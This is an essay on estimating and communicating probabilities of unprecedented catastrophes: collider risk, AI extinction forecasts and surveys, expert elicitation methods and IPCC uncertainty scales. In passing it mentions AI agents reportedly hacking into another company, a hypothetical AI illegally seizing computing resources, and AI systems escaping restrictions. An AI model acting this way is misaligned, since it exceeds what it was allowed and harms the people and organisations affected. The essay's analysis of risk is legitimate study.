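The LHC has since run for years without harming anyone. This hardly distinguishes a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a billion, because either would almost certainly have produced the same result. The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes a stronger claim about artificial intelligence (AI). It compares a theory on which advanced AI ends in disaster with one on which it doesn't. Both predict the history we have seen so far, so another year without disaster doesn't change their relative odds, and a forecaster's probability of disaster reflects the theory she started with.

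Whether this is right depends on when the dangerous theory predicts a catastrophe. Suppose it gives a 10% chance of catastrophe every year and the safer theory gives 0.1%. Ten quiet years have a probability of 35% under the first and 99% under the second, so the record favours the safer theory by almost 3 to 1. (This is disputed for extinction, because survivors see a quiet record under both theories.) But suppose the dangerous theory predicts no catastrophe until AI systems pass some threshold of ability. Ten quiet years before that point then have a probability of 100% under this theory, so they don't count against it. Many people who worry about AI hold the second kind of theory, so the essay's argument applies to them, but not to anyone who keeps predicting disaster for next year.

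The essay's remedy is to look for precursors, events that should come before a catastrophe and that the theories predict with different probabilities. Its example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million of computing resources on its own. Suppose this has a 60% chance of happening by 2030 under the dangerous theory and a 10% chance under the safer one. If it happens, someone who began with 50% confidence in the dangerous theory moves to 86%, and someone who began with 1% moves to 5.7%. If it doesn't happen, they fall to 31% and 0.4%. Either result moves both people in the same direction but leaves them far apart, and it would take several such events to bring them close to agreement.

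People also have to agree beforehand on what a precursor would mean. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Someone who expects humans to lose control of AI will probably see this as a step towards disaster, while someone who expects governments to act after early warnings might become less worried. The essay describes a similar disagreement over an AI that finds many security flaws, and argues that more such news can leave the two sides disagreeing as much as before. If neither side said in advance how probable such an incident was, each can choose a likelihood afterwards that suits its theory.

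Physicists broke this kind of tie for strangelets. RHIC's measurements showed that its collisions produce particles much as a simple model of a hot gas predicts. According to that model, a more energetic collider should make strangelets even more rarely, if they exist. This tested account of how particles form let Ellis and colleagues use RHIC's uneventful collisions as evidence about the LHC. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a theory also predicts smaller and more frequent disasters, we can test it by comparing those predictions with what happens. Neither method works for AI unless someone has a theory that connects today's incidents to extinction and makes predictions about those incidents that could turn out to be wrong.

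### Ten percent as advice to a government

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Policymakers in Washington and Sacramento were then working on new restrictions. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). The journalist Amanda Shendruk complained in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that the figure sounds scientific but is not based on data.

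The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a detailed case against using such figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Like Dethier, they object only to the use of these figures in public policy, not to their use by companies and other private decision-makers. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that if the restriction rests on a probability, the forecaster has to supply that explanation. They think there are only three ways to do so.

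Inductive estimates start from past cases, as when an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor say these are no evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deductive estimates start from a reliable model of how something works, and nobody has one for technological progress and how governments will respond to it. That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call guesses.

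She might point to her track record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by imagining two forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. The other also knows it but never reports less than 1%, so a risk of 1 in a million becomes 1 in 100. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a standard scoring rule would need around a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster reliably. The number is so high partly because the two are forecasting different events. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone answers.

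They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. A comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that some optimists may give low forecasts because they expect governments to regulate or ban dangerous systems. Such a forecast would be a poor argument against regulation, because it assumes that regulation will happen.

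### What the surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar and the organisers describe how 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy. There were 89 experts on various risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Few people changed their minds. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the tournament's 5th and 95th percentiles, excluding seven people, as about 1 in a million and 37%, a factor of nearly 400,000 apart.

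Results on shorter-term questions haven't settled which group is right. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It also says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that it is not yet known whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.

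The research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger sample in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and that about 10% replied. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. A change in wording greatly affected another result. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, but they gave even odds that every occupation would be automatable only by 2098.

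The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at a Harvard event was asked a version of the same extinction question, and that its median answer before the event was between 40 and 60%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models. Such models learn from published text, which includes earlier surveys, so their answers may add no evidence.

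The Forecasting Research Institute asked about these risks again between May 19 and June 10, 2026, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results. Forecasters estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, a less extreme outcome than extinction. They answered once assuming that AI progress stays slow until 2030, and once assuming that it is rapid.

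| Median expert's forecast of such a catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This design is more useful to a government than a single figure, because a council that can't observe the probability of extinction can still observe how fast AI systems improve, and use that evidence to tell which column applies. The percentages within each column still rest on judgement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half the total variation in the panel's earlier forecasts on other AI questions to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

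The panel also forecast a smaller event: AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters' figure was slightly higher than the experts' here, although their figures for extinction in 2022 were much lower. This suggests that the earlier disagreement was less about whether AI will do serious harm than about how such harm could grow to kill everyone, which is the step with the least evidence.

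### Does refusing a number avoid the problem?

Ord and colleagues in effect answered part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay sixteen years before it appeared, by asking what someone must believe to run the LHC. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the world has 6.5 billion people, then the chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument, multiplied by the chance that the argument is flawed, P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A), can't exceed about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. A government that goes ahead is therefore relying on a limit of this kind, whether or not it states it.

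The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a safety requirement would cost $8 billion and cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. Suppose also that the government values the loss at $1 million for each of 8 billion people and ignores future generations. The requirement is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 100,000. A government that rejects it because nobody knows the probability acts as if the probability were lower than that.

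This is a good objection to treating "no number" as a neutral position, but the government's refusal may not reveal what probability it accepts. The government may think the requirement wouldn't work, in which case its refusal implies nothing about the chance of extinction, or it may reject expected utility as a rule for such decisions. Even if the refusal does imply something about the probability, it implies only a limit, so it can't show that 10% is right or even better supported than 0.1%.

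Decisions may not need a precise figure, though. Another comment on Hanania's essay argues that policy should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%. In the example, both figures are far above the threshold, as are the medians of both groups in the 2022 tournament. But the tournament's 5th percentile, 1 in a million, is below it. Anyone who argues that precision is unnecessary because 2% and 17% lead to similar policy has to explain why that forecaster's estimate can be disregarded.

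Narayanan and Kapoor argue from legitimacy that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the belief that advanced AI is safe enough to build is also controversial, and people who reject it will bear the consequences if it is wrong. Kent similarly complained that the public had no say in how much risk from colliders the physicists thought acceptable. So permitting a danger requires justification, just as restricting one does. This doesn't make the 10% figure a finding, but it weakens the case for ignoring the risk until someone can calculate it.

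### What a record adds

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. They can also track individual asteroids and calculate their paths. These observations bear directly on the risk, so astronomers who start with different priors soon reach similar estimates.

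Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. That figure is mostly supported by observations, but they don't show whether humans would die out after an impact, so Kent puts the annual risk of extinction between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Even the asteroid estimate therefore depends partly on judgement, but within Kent's range that judgement changes the answer by at most a factor of ten.

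Astronomical evidence rules out a large risk of disaster from colliders if certain assumptions about unseen particles hold. Any estimate below the limit set by this evidence comes from physical theory and a judgement about what would happen if that theory were wrong. An adviser could report the limit, with its assumptions, as a scientific result. If she reported 1 in a billion as the actual chance of disaster, that figure would come mostly from her prior.

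Estimates of extinction from AI are based on the least evidence of the three. Observations of how quickly the systems improve and how often they escape restrictions can reasonably move a forecast up or down. But nothing yet observed establishes the chance that such failures end in extinction, and well-informed people who spent months exchanging arguments still gave answers from 1 in a million to more than 1 in 3. An adviser can truthfully tell a government that the median researcher in a survey said 10%, but the government would be mistaken to read this finding about researchers as a measurement of the risk.

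## Does asking many experts turn a prior into evidence?

Structured expert elicitation collects judgements more carefully than surveys like those on extinction from AI. Analysts have used it for volcanoes, melting ice sheets, toxic chemicals and earthquakes near nuclear plants, where decisions could not wait for better data. They hope that a panel's combined judgement will be less arbitrary than one adviser's prior, and for some kinds of question they can check whether it is.

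### How an elicitation works

Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016), in *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, describe a Dutch example. The housing ministry had to decide how far homes should be from sites that handle chlorine, ammonia and similar chemicals. Nobody can run experiments to find out what dose kills people. Extrapolating from laboratory animals requires debatable assumptions and leaves out much of what toxicologists know about how a chemical acts in the body. The study's organisers therefore recruited 27 toxicologists, about five for each chemical.

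The analysts who run such a study start by defining the quantity. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, recommend describing an experiment that would be possible in principle but not in practice, so that every expert answers the same question. The analysts then warn the experts about common errors, such as overconfidence and anchoring (staying too close to the first number one hears). Each expert reviews the research and usually gives a median, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The analysts then combine the answers.

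People who run expert elicitations have to make choices at every stage. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports a lack of empirical evidence for almost all the available choices of method.

Researchers have tested ways of averaging experts' judgments. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, where neither expert expects it to be. Averaging their probabilities instead leaves both ranges plausible. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"*, checked the first method against questions with known answers in 33 studies. Its ranges failed a standard statistical test in 18 of the studies.

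### Weighting experts by their test results

The simplest rule gives every expert's distribution the same weight. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the Classical Model, which the Dutch study used. Analysts add test questions from the experts' own field, often about ten, to which they know the answers or soon will. They use the results to set each expert's weight:

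weight ∝ accuracy × informativeness

The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Such an expert's 90% ranges should miss the answer to about one question in ten. If we count only misses, the chance that they miss five or more out of ten is about 1 in 600. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

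Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from 2006 to 2019, with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts passed the standard test of accuracy, though most panels included one or two who did. Knowing a subject well evidently doesn't make someone good at judging how much they know, which is a reason not to rely on a single adviser's prior.

The answers to the real questions are rarely known soon after a study. Cooke and colleagues therefore set the weights using about four-fifths of the test questions and scored the panels on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. In a separate comparison using all the test questions, a simple average of the experts' medians was typically about 1.6 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted estimate.

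They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by shuffling answers among the members of each panel. The real panel's average accuracy landed in the top 5% of the shuffled results in 20 studies, whereas luck alone would have put it there in two or three.

On the held-back questions, however, performance weights did better because they gave narrower ranges. Their average accuracy score was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A government that mainly fears extreme outcomes might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give. Performance weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received weight on at least one selection of test questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the selection. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general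 but don't validate any particular weighted answer.

The studies covered subjects such as invasive carp, airport safety, antibiotic resistance and food prices after Brexit. They show that people who do well on some questions in their field tend to do well on others whose answers analysts can check. Bamber and colleagues argue that we can still test the experts who judge a model when we can't check the model against measurements. Their argument is persuasive for an ice sheet, because glaciologists can answer test questions about measured changes in ice. Someone who forecasts human extinction can answer test questions about next year's AI systems, but concluding that skill at those questions carries over to forecasting extinction requires a further judgement.

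Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, sets out when governments should use expert elicitation. Morgan, an engineer who studies public policy, distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. Morgan also says that elicitation should build on the best available research, and would use it only when that research will not provide enough knowledge for a timely decision. The paper warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for doing the research. Extinction from AI may well meet the condition about timing, but it is doubtful that anyone knows enough to make an informed prediction about it.

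### Earthquakes and nuclear plants

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The government and the electricity industry asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) for guidance. In the committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that such differences came from analysts' procedures rather than technical disagreements. The procedure the committee designed is also called SSHAC, and the current version is in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

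The procedure separates roles that an ordinary adviser combines. "Resource experts" present data without arguing for an interpretation. "Proponent experts" argue for particular models and defend them against challenges. A team of evaluators questions both groups and then builds a model of where earthquakes may start and how strongly the ground would shake.

The evaluators may not act as advocates, even for models they developed. They must represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and its limits. An evaluator who favours one model must still give weight to a rival that a competent colleague could defend, and the team must document its reasons for excluding any model.

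A panel of independent reviewers follows the whole study. They judge whether the evaluators considered the relevant evidence and justified their choices, not whether they themselves agree with the model. The study isn't complete until they give their verdict in writing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also suggests showing early results to the evaluators only in relative terms, because they might otherwise drift towards a level of shaking that the plant's design can withstand.

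This largely answers Dethier's objection that an expert shouldn't present a conclusion as a scientific finding if it depends on a personal prior. The evaluators report which interpretations the evidence leaves open, and other specialists can dispute that report. The study's records must be detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation, so a critic could also repeat it with different weights.

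The evaluators still have to choose the weights, and the calculation treats those weights as probabilities. But a model that a third of specialists could defend doesn't necessarily have a one-third chance of being right. The Commission says there is "no quantitative test" of whether the evaluators have captured the range correctly, and that if one existed, nobody would need the procedure. Confidence in the result comes from following the rules and from the reviewers' endorsement. These are good grounds for believing that the evaluators were impartial, but impartial people can make the same mistake. The Commission also warns that the distributions may be too narrow, because people underestimate what they don't know and because the published models may not cover every possibility.

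The procedure is also expensive. A National Academies panel that reviewed the original report expected only major critical facilities to use the full version. American nuclear plants used a demanding version when they reassessed their earthquake hazards after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. A town council with one river and one hydrologist probably couldn't afford such a study.

### Do experts have single probabilities to report?

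Most elicitations rest on the assumption that each expert already has a probability, which the interviewer only has to draw out. Ellsberg's urns gave reason to doubt this, since many people bet on them in ways that no probabilities can explain. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, tested the assumption on 29 climate scientists.

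Each scientist first gave three values for climate sensitivity (S) in the usual way. Suppose a scientist's median was 3°C. The researchers then presented her with three choices between bets with a $50 prize:

1. Red or blue, on a ball from an urn with 50 of each colour.
2. S above 3°C, or S below 3°C.
3. Red from the urn, or S above 3°C.

If she is indifferent in the first two choices, she is treating red and "S above 3°C" as even chances, so she should also be indifferent in the third. If she prefers either the urn or the bet on S, no single set of probabilities fits her choices. The researchers ran similar tests at each scientist's 5th and 95th percentiles. They also gave everyone a version of Ellsberg's problem, with one urn of known contents and one of unknown.

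| | No probabilities fit the bets on S | Bets on S were consistent |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities fit the bets on urns | 3 | 6 |
| Bets on urns were consistent | 2 | 18 |

Five of the 29 scientists, or 17%, made bets on S that no probabilities could explain. A third of those who had shown a dislike of unknown odds in Ellsberg's problem made such bets, compared with a tenth of the others. Millner and colleagues infer that these scientists were treating S like an urn of unknown contents. If the two kinds of behaviour were unrelated, a link at least this strong would appear by chance about 8% of the time. The figure was 4.5% for bets at the 95th percentile alone, which fits the general view that the temperature record constrains high values least.

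These numbers are so small that a different choice by one or two people could have removed the pattern. Most of the scientists bet as if they had a single probability, but the researchers deliberately chose one of the most studied quantities in climate science, and they expect the problem to be worse for less familiar ones. Someone who bets consistently may also have very little evidence for her probability. The experiment shows that an interview can produce exact percentiles from someone whose beliefs are not that exact, and so create part of the prior it was supposed to record.

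### Asking experts for their priors alone

In an ordinary elicitation, experts weigh the evidence in their heads and report the result, so nobody can tell how much of the answer came from the data. Marvel and Webb propose separating the experts' priors from the data. The organisers of an assessment would choose the evidence and the model for interpreting it, and publish both choices. The experts would supply only their priors for quantities in the model, such as the climate feedback parameter λ, and the organisers would update every prior with the same evidence.

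Let P_i(θ) be expert i's prior for an unknown quantity θ, and let a_i be that expert's starting weight. The panel's prior is the weighted average:

P(θ) = Σ a_i × P_i(θ)

Once the evidence Y is in, the panel's posterior is an average of the experts' posteriors, with new weights ã_i:

ã_i = a_i × m_i / Σ (a_j × m_j), where m_i = ∫ P(Y | θ) × P_i(θ) dθ

The number m_i is the probability that expert i's prior gave to the evidence. An expert's weight rises if their prior gave the evidence a higher probability than their colleagues' priors did. Marvel and Webb recommend starting with equal weights.

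Marvel and Webb illustrate the method with three imaginary experts. Expert A thinks that λ is fairly small, and even allows that a warming planet might shed less heat instead of more. Expert B thinks that λ is larger. After both update on the evidence from the 2020 assessment, their posteriors are almost identical. Expert C is nearly certain that the size of λ is 3, which implies an S of about 1.3°C, and the evidence hardly changes C's mind. But when they pool A with C, the result is almost the same as A's posterior, because C's weight in the pool has fallen to almost nothing.

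For example, suppose the evidence puts the size of λ at 1.3, give or take 0.4. Let A's prior be a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and let C's be centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. C's posterior is still centred on 2.9. But the evidence is about 1,800 times as probable under A's prior as under C's, so C gets less than 0.1% of the weight.

C loses weight because C's prior is far from the evidence, not because C is certain. Suppose another expert had been as certain as C, but had believed that the size of λ was 1.3. In a pool with A, that expert would end up with 73% of the weight. This may be a fair reward for knowledge, or the expert may just have been lucky.

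The method prevents experts from influencing the result by choosing favourable data. It is harder to ensure that their priors predate the evidence, because anyone qualified to join the panel has probably read the studies the organisers will use. Lewis objected to this kind of double counting in expert priors. The starting weights are also a prior, about which expert to believe. Marvel and Webb think these weights are much easier to set than a prior over rival climate models, because setting them requires only a view of the quality of each expert's initial beliefs, not an understanding of physics.

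### When no evidence can reweight the panel

If every expert's prior gave the evidence the same probability, m_i is the same for all of them and cancels out of the formula. Each expert keeps their starting weight, and the panel's answer depends on whom the organisers invited and how they combined the estimates. Suppose nineteen experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% and one puts it at 10%. The average is 0.51%, but the median is 0.01%. If the organisers invite one more person who says 10%, the average almost doubles and the median stays the same.

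A record without disasters can be more misleading than no evidence. Suppose three hydrologists hold the three flood priors, Beta(1, 1), Beta(0.5, 0.5) and Beta(0.1, 0.9). After a century without floods, a simple average of their estimates for next year is about 0.5%. Marvel and Webb's formula gives 90% of the weight to the hydrologist with Beta(0.1, 0.9), because that prior gave the highest probability to a century without floods, and the panel's estimate falls to 0.15%. If a fourth hydrologist who is certain that floods are impossible joins the panel, that hydrologist gets 60% of the weight and the estimate falls to 0.06%. Each further year without a flood would shift more weight to the fourth hydrologist.

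Marvel and Webb designed their formula for quantities like λ, which measurements directly inform, and it works well there. For events that have never happened, equal weights may be safer, even though they carry no information about who is right.

Pooling still has some value in these cases, even though it adds no observations of the river. It limits the influence of any one expert and makes it harder for an adviser to pick a prior that suits a preferred policy. If the organisers publish the individual answers, a government can also see how much the experts disagree.

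Agreement within a panel might seem to add something, but this depends on how independently the experts reached it. Suppose that each expert's error is equally large on average, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. Averaging N experts then reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, twenty experts give as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and a panel of any size gives less than two independent experts would. Nobody can measure ρ for unprecedented events, because that would require comparing the experts' answers with the truth.

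Experts may share many of their errors. Majszak and Jebeile (2023), in *Expert judgment in climate science*, describe how scientists acquire much of their know-how through a long apprenticeship in a research community. Mistaken assumptions can spread in the same way. The IPCC similarly discounted the agreement among climate models because the models share some of their errors. The SSHAC guidelines recommend against letting one organisation dominate the team of evaluators, which helps if other organisations teach something different.

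Agreement among experts with shared training can still be informative. Structural engineers agree about how much weight a steel beam can carry partly because they learned from similar textbooks, but engineers have also tested what they learned by building bridges for generations. Without a comparable test, agreement may reflect only what the field teaches, and disagreement is more informative. If people with similar training have read the same papers and their estimates still differ by a factor of thousands, the evidence has not settled the question. A government that receives only the panel's average will not learn this.

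## Can an adviser do without a single prior?

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. Modellers produced them using six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about what drives emissions. They attached no probabilities to the scenarios and argued that nobody could. Climate researchers have disagreed about this ever since, which has led them to look for other ways to tell governments what they know.

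### Probabilities for emissions

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider wanted experts to supply the probabilities. The IPCC summarised the argument in 2007, saying that if experts don't assign them, decision-makers will, without the established techniques for controlling well-known biases. In July 2001, for example, two climate scientists treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely in order to calculate the chances of future warming. Equal weighting is less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on how many scenarios of each kind the modellers happened to write. A few more variations on a high-emission future would have raised the calculated probability of high warming.

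Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, took the opposite view in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) explain in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* that the scenarios' creators thought probabilities would mislead people, partly because societies are "reflexive", meaning that they react to what they learn about themselves. Measurements can reveal the value of climate sensitivity, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, but future emissions depend on what governments decide, including the governments that receive the advice. An adviser who gives a high-emission future a 20% chance is therefore partly guessing whether her own client will act.

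The dispute resumed in 2020 over RCP8.5, a widely used scenario with very high emissions. The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called it a highly unlikely worst case. They wanted the IPCC to concentrate on scenarios that lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, and to give all the scenarios best-estimate probabilities. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert replied in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* that a single set of probabilities could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty. Sea defences take a long time to plan and may have to last more than 50 years, so their designers need to consider unlikely futures as well as likely ones.

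Lawrence and colleagues nevertheless agreed that the IPCC should say RCP8.5 is not among the most likely scenarios. That is a judgement about probability, though a much weaker one than assigning a percentage.

The scenarios for the next IPCC report contain a similar judgement. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) describe futures with high, medium and low levels of climate change. They left out emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor, which they said had "become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) calls this a routine update and stresses that scenarios are projections, not predictions. But within weeks the political scientist Roger Pielke wrote that the old scenarios describe "impossible futures" (*RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*,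 2026). The shift from "implausible" to "impossible" supports Schneider's prediction that readers would supply their own probabilities.

### Keeping several priors

An adviser who doesn't want to choose one prior can keep a set of priors, update each on the same evidence, and report the range of results. After a hundred years without a flood, the three flood priors give a range of about 0.1 to 1% for the chance of a flood next year.

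The width of a range can also show how much evidence there is. Suppose the adviser admits every Beta prior that counts for two imaginary years (a + b = 2), whatever its mean. After k flood years in n, the estimates run from k / (n + 2) to (k + 2) / (n + 2). Before anyone looks at the records, the range is 0 to 100%. It narrows to 29.4 to 31.4% after 30 flood years in a hundred, and to 0 to 2% after a hundred years with no floods.

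The council still needs a way to choose. *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) surveys the rules for deciding with a set of priors. The best known, maximin expected utility, judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. Gilboa and colleagues derived this cautious rule from their two conditions.

Suppose the council has a third option besides building the barrier and doing nothing. It could raise the river's embankments for $20 million a year, which would halve the damage from any flood. The table gives the expected annual cost of each option in millions of dollars, including flood damage.

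| Option | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.1, 0.9) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 98 | 50 | 10 | 98 |
| Raise embankments | 69 | 45 | 25 | 69 |
| Build barrier | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Each prior favours a different option. Under maximin only the last column matters, so the council builds the barrier. Critics think this is too cautious, because it ignores how well the other options do under the other priors. A milder rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases. With equal weights, doing nothing costs 54, embankments cost 47 and the barrier costs 60, so the council raises the embankments. The council could also average each option's cost across all the priors, but Bradley and colleagues point out that it would then choose exactly as if it had a single prior.

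The size of the set matters as much as the rule. If the adviser admits priors worth ten imaginary years instead of two, the highest estimate rises from 2% to 9%, and the most the council would pay for the barrier under maximin rises from $196 million a year to $909 million. If she admits every conceivable prior, the range is too wide to be useful. It is still 0 to 100% after a century without floods, because some priors are so strong that the records hardly change them. Under maximin, a town would then be willing to pay almost $10 billion a year. If the council instead required the same verdict under every prior, it could never rule out any option that costs less than the flood.

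Bradley and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities that are implausible even if the evidence doesn't strictly contradict them. That keeps the range useful, but someone has to decide what is implausible. The philosopher John Broome, whom they quote, would not use a range at all. He thinks expected value theory is so well founded that people without firm probabilities should stick with it and do their best.

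Some people who share Broome's preference for a single number would also say how easily it could change. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* takes this approach. The adviser might say that her estimate is 0.5%, but that a study of old flood deposits could easily move it to 0.1% or 1%. The council would get a number it can use and a reason to pay for the study. However, an adviser needs a prior to reach 0.5%, so this approach suits someone who is willing to defend one.

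### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC often gives a range of probabilities together with a separate judgment of the evidence. It calls the range "likelihood", meaning probability rather than the likelihood in Bayes' rule. "Very unlikely", for instance, means a probability of 0 to 10%. It calls the judgment "confidence", and its scientists choose one of five levels, from very low to very high, by considering how much evidence there is, how good it is, and how well it agrees. In 2013 they wrote that climate sensitivity (S) was "very unlikely" to exceed 6°C, with medium confidence.

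This is more informative than a probability alone, but the categories are too coarse for some decisions. All three flood estimates count as "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1%), although each would lead the council to a different option.

Bradley and colleagues wanted to know how a government could use both scales in a decision. They propose arranging probability distributions in nested sets, like circles on a target. The innermost set contains the distributions that the experts find most plausible. Each larger set adds less plausible ones, so the experts can be more confident that it contains the right distribution. Greater confidence therefore requires a wider range of probabilities. In their illustration, the chance that S exceeds 6°C is between 0 and 10% at medium confidence and between 0 and 20% at high confidence.

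In a model by Brian Hill, one of the three, the decision-maker picks a set according to what is at stake, then applies a rule such as maximin to it. Someone deciding whether to ride a bus without a ticket can use the innermost set, but someone deciding whether to build a nuclear plant near a town should use a larger one. Ordinary maximin can't require more caution for the plant, because multiplying all the gains and losses by 100,000 doesn't change how it ranks the options.

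Suppose a government would pay for an expensive precaution only if the chance of S above 6°C could be 15% or more. It should then pay if it requires high confidence, but not if it requires only medium confidence. How much confidence to require is a question about values, which the government can answer for itself. But the IPCC usually reports each finding at only one confidence level, so its authors have already partly answered it. Bradley and colleagues recommend reporting some findings at two confidence levels and asking policymakers early on which levels they need.

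Harris, in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, objects that nobody has said what the distributions in these sets are. They could be candidates for an objective probability, as if S were the result of a die roll, but most of the spread in published distributions for S comes from scientists' limited knowledge, not from chance. They could instead be beliefs that someone might hold after considering all the evidence, but then scientists would need many such distributions for each quantity. Few teams have combined all the evidence into one distribution even for S, which scientists have studied far more than most quantities. There is also no accepted method for ranking a set of such distributions by plausibility.

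That leaves the distributions in the published literature, and Harris thinks sorting these into nested sets would be a mistake. Each usually reflects only one part of the evidence, such as the last ice age or recent warming, so it doesn't represent what anyone believes overall. If two independent kinds of evidence each make a value of S below 2°C improbable, together they make it even more improbable. A set containing both distributions would miss this, because its range can't be narrower than the ranges of its members.

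This is a serious objection to using published distributions, but it doesn't rule out nested sets altogether. In their 2020 assessment, Sherwood and colleagues combined all their evidence under two priors. An adviser could put the baseline result in an inner set and add the result from the flat prior on S in an outer one. She would have to justify that order, as Harris says, but she could give reasons for it.

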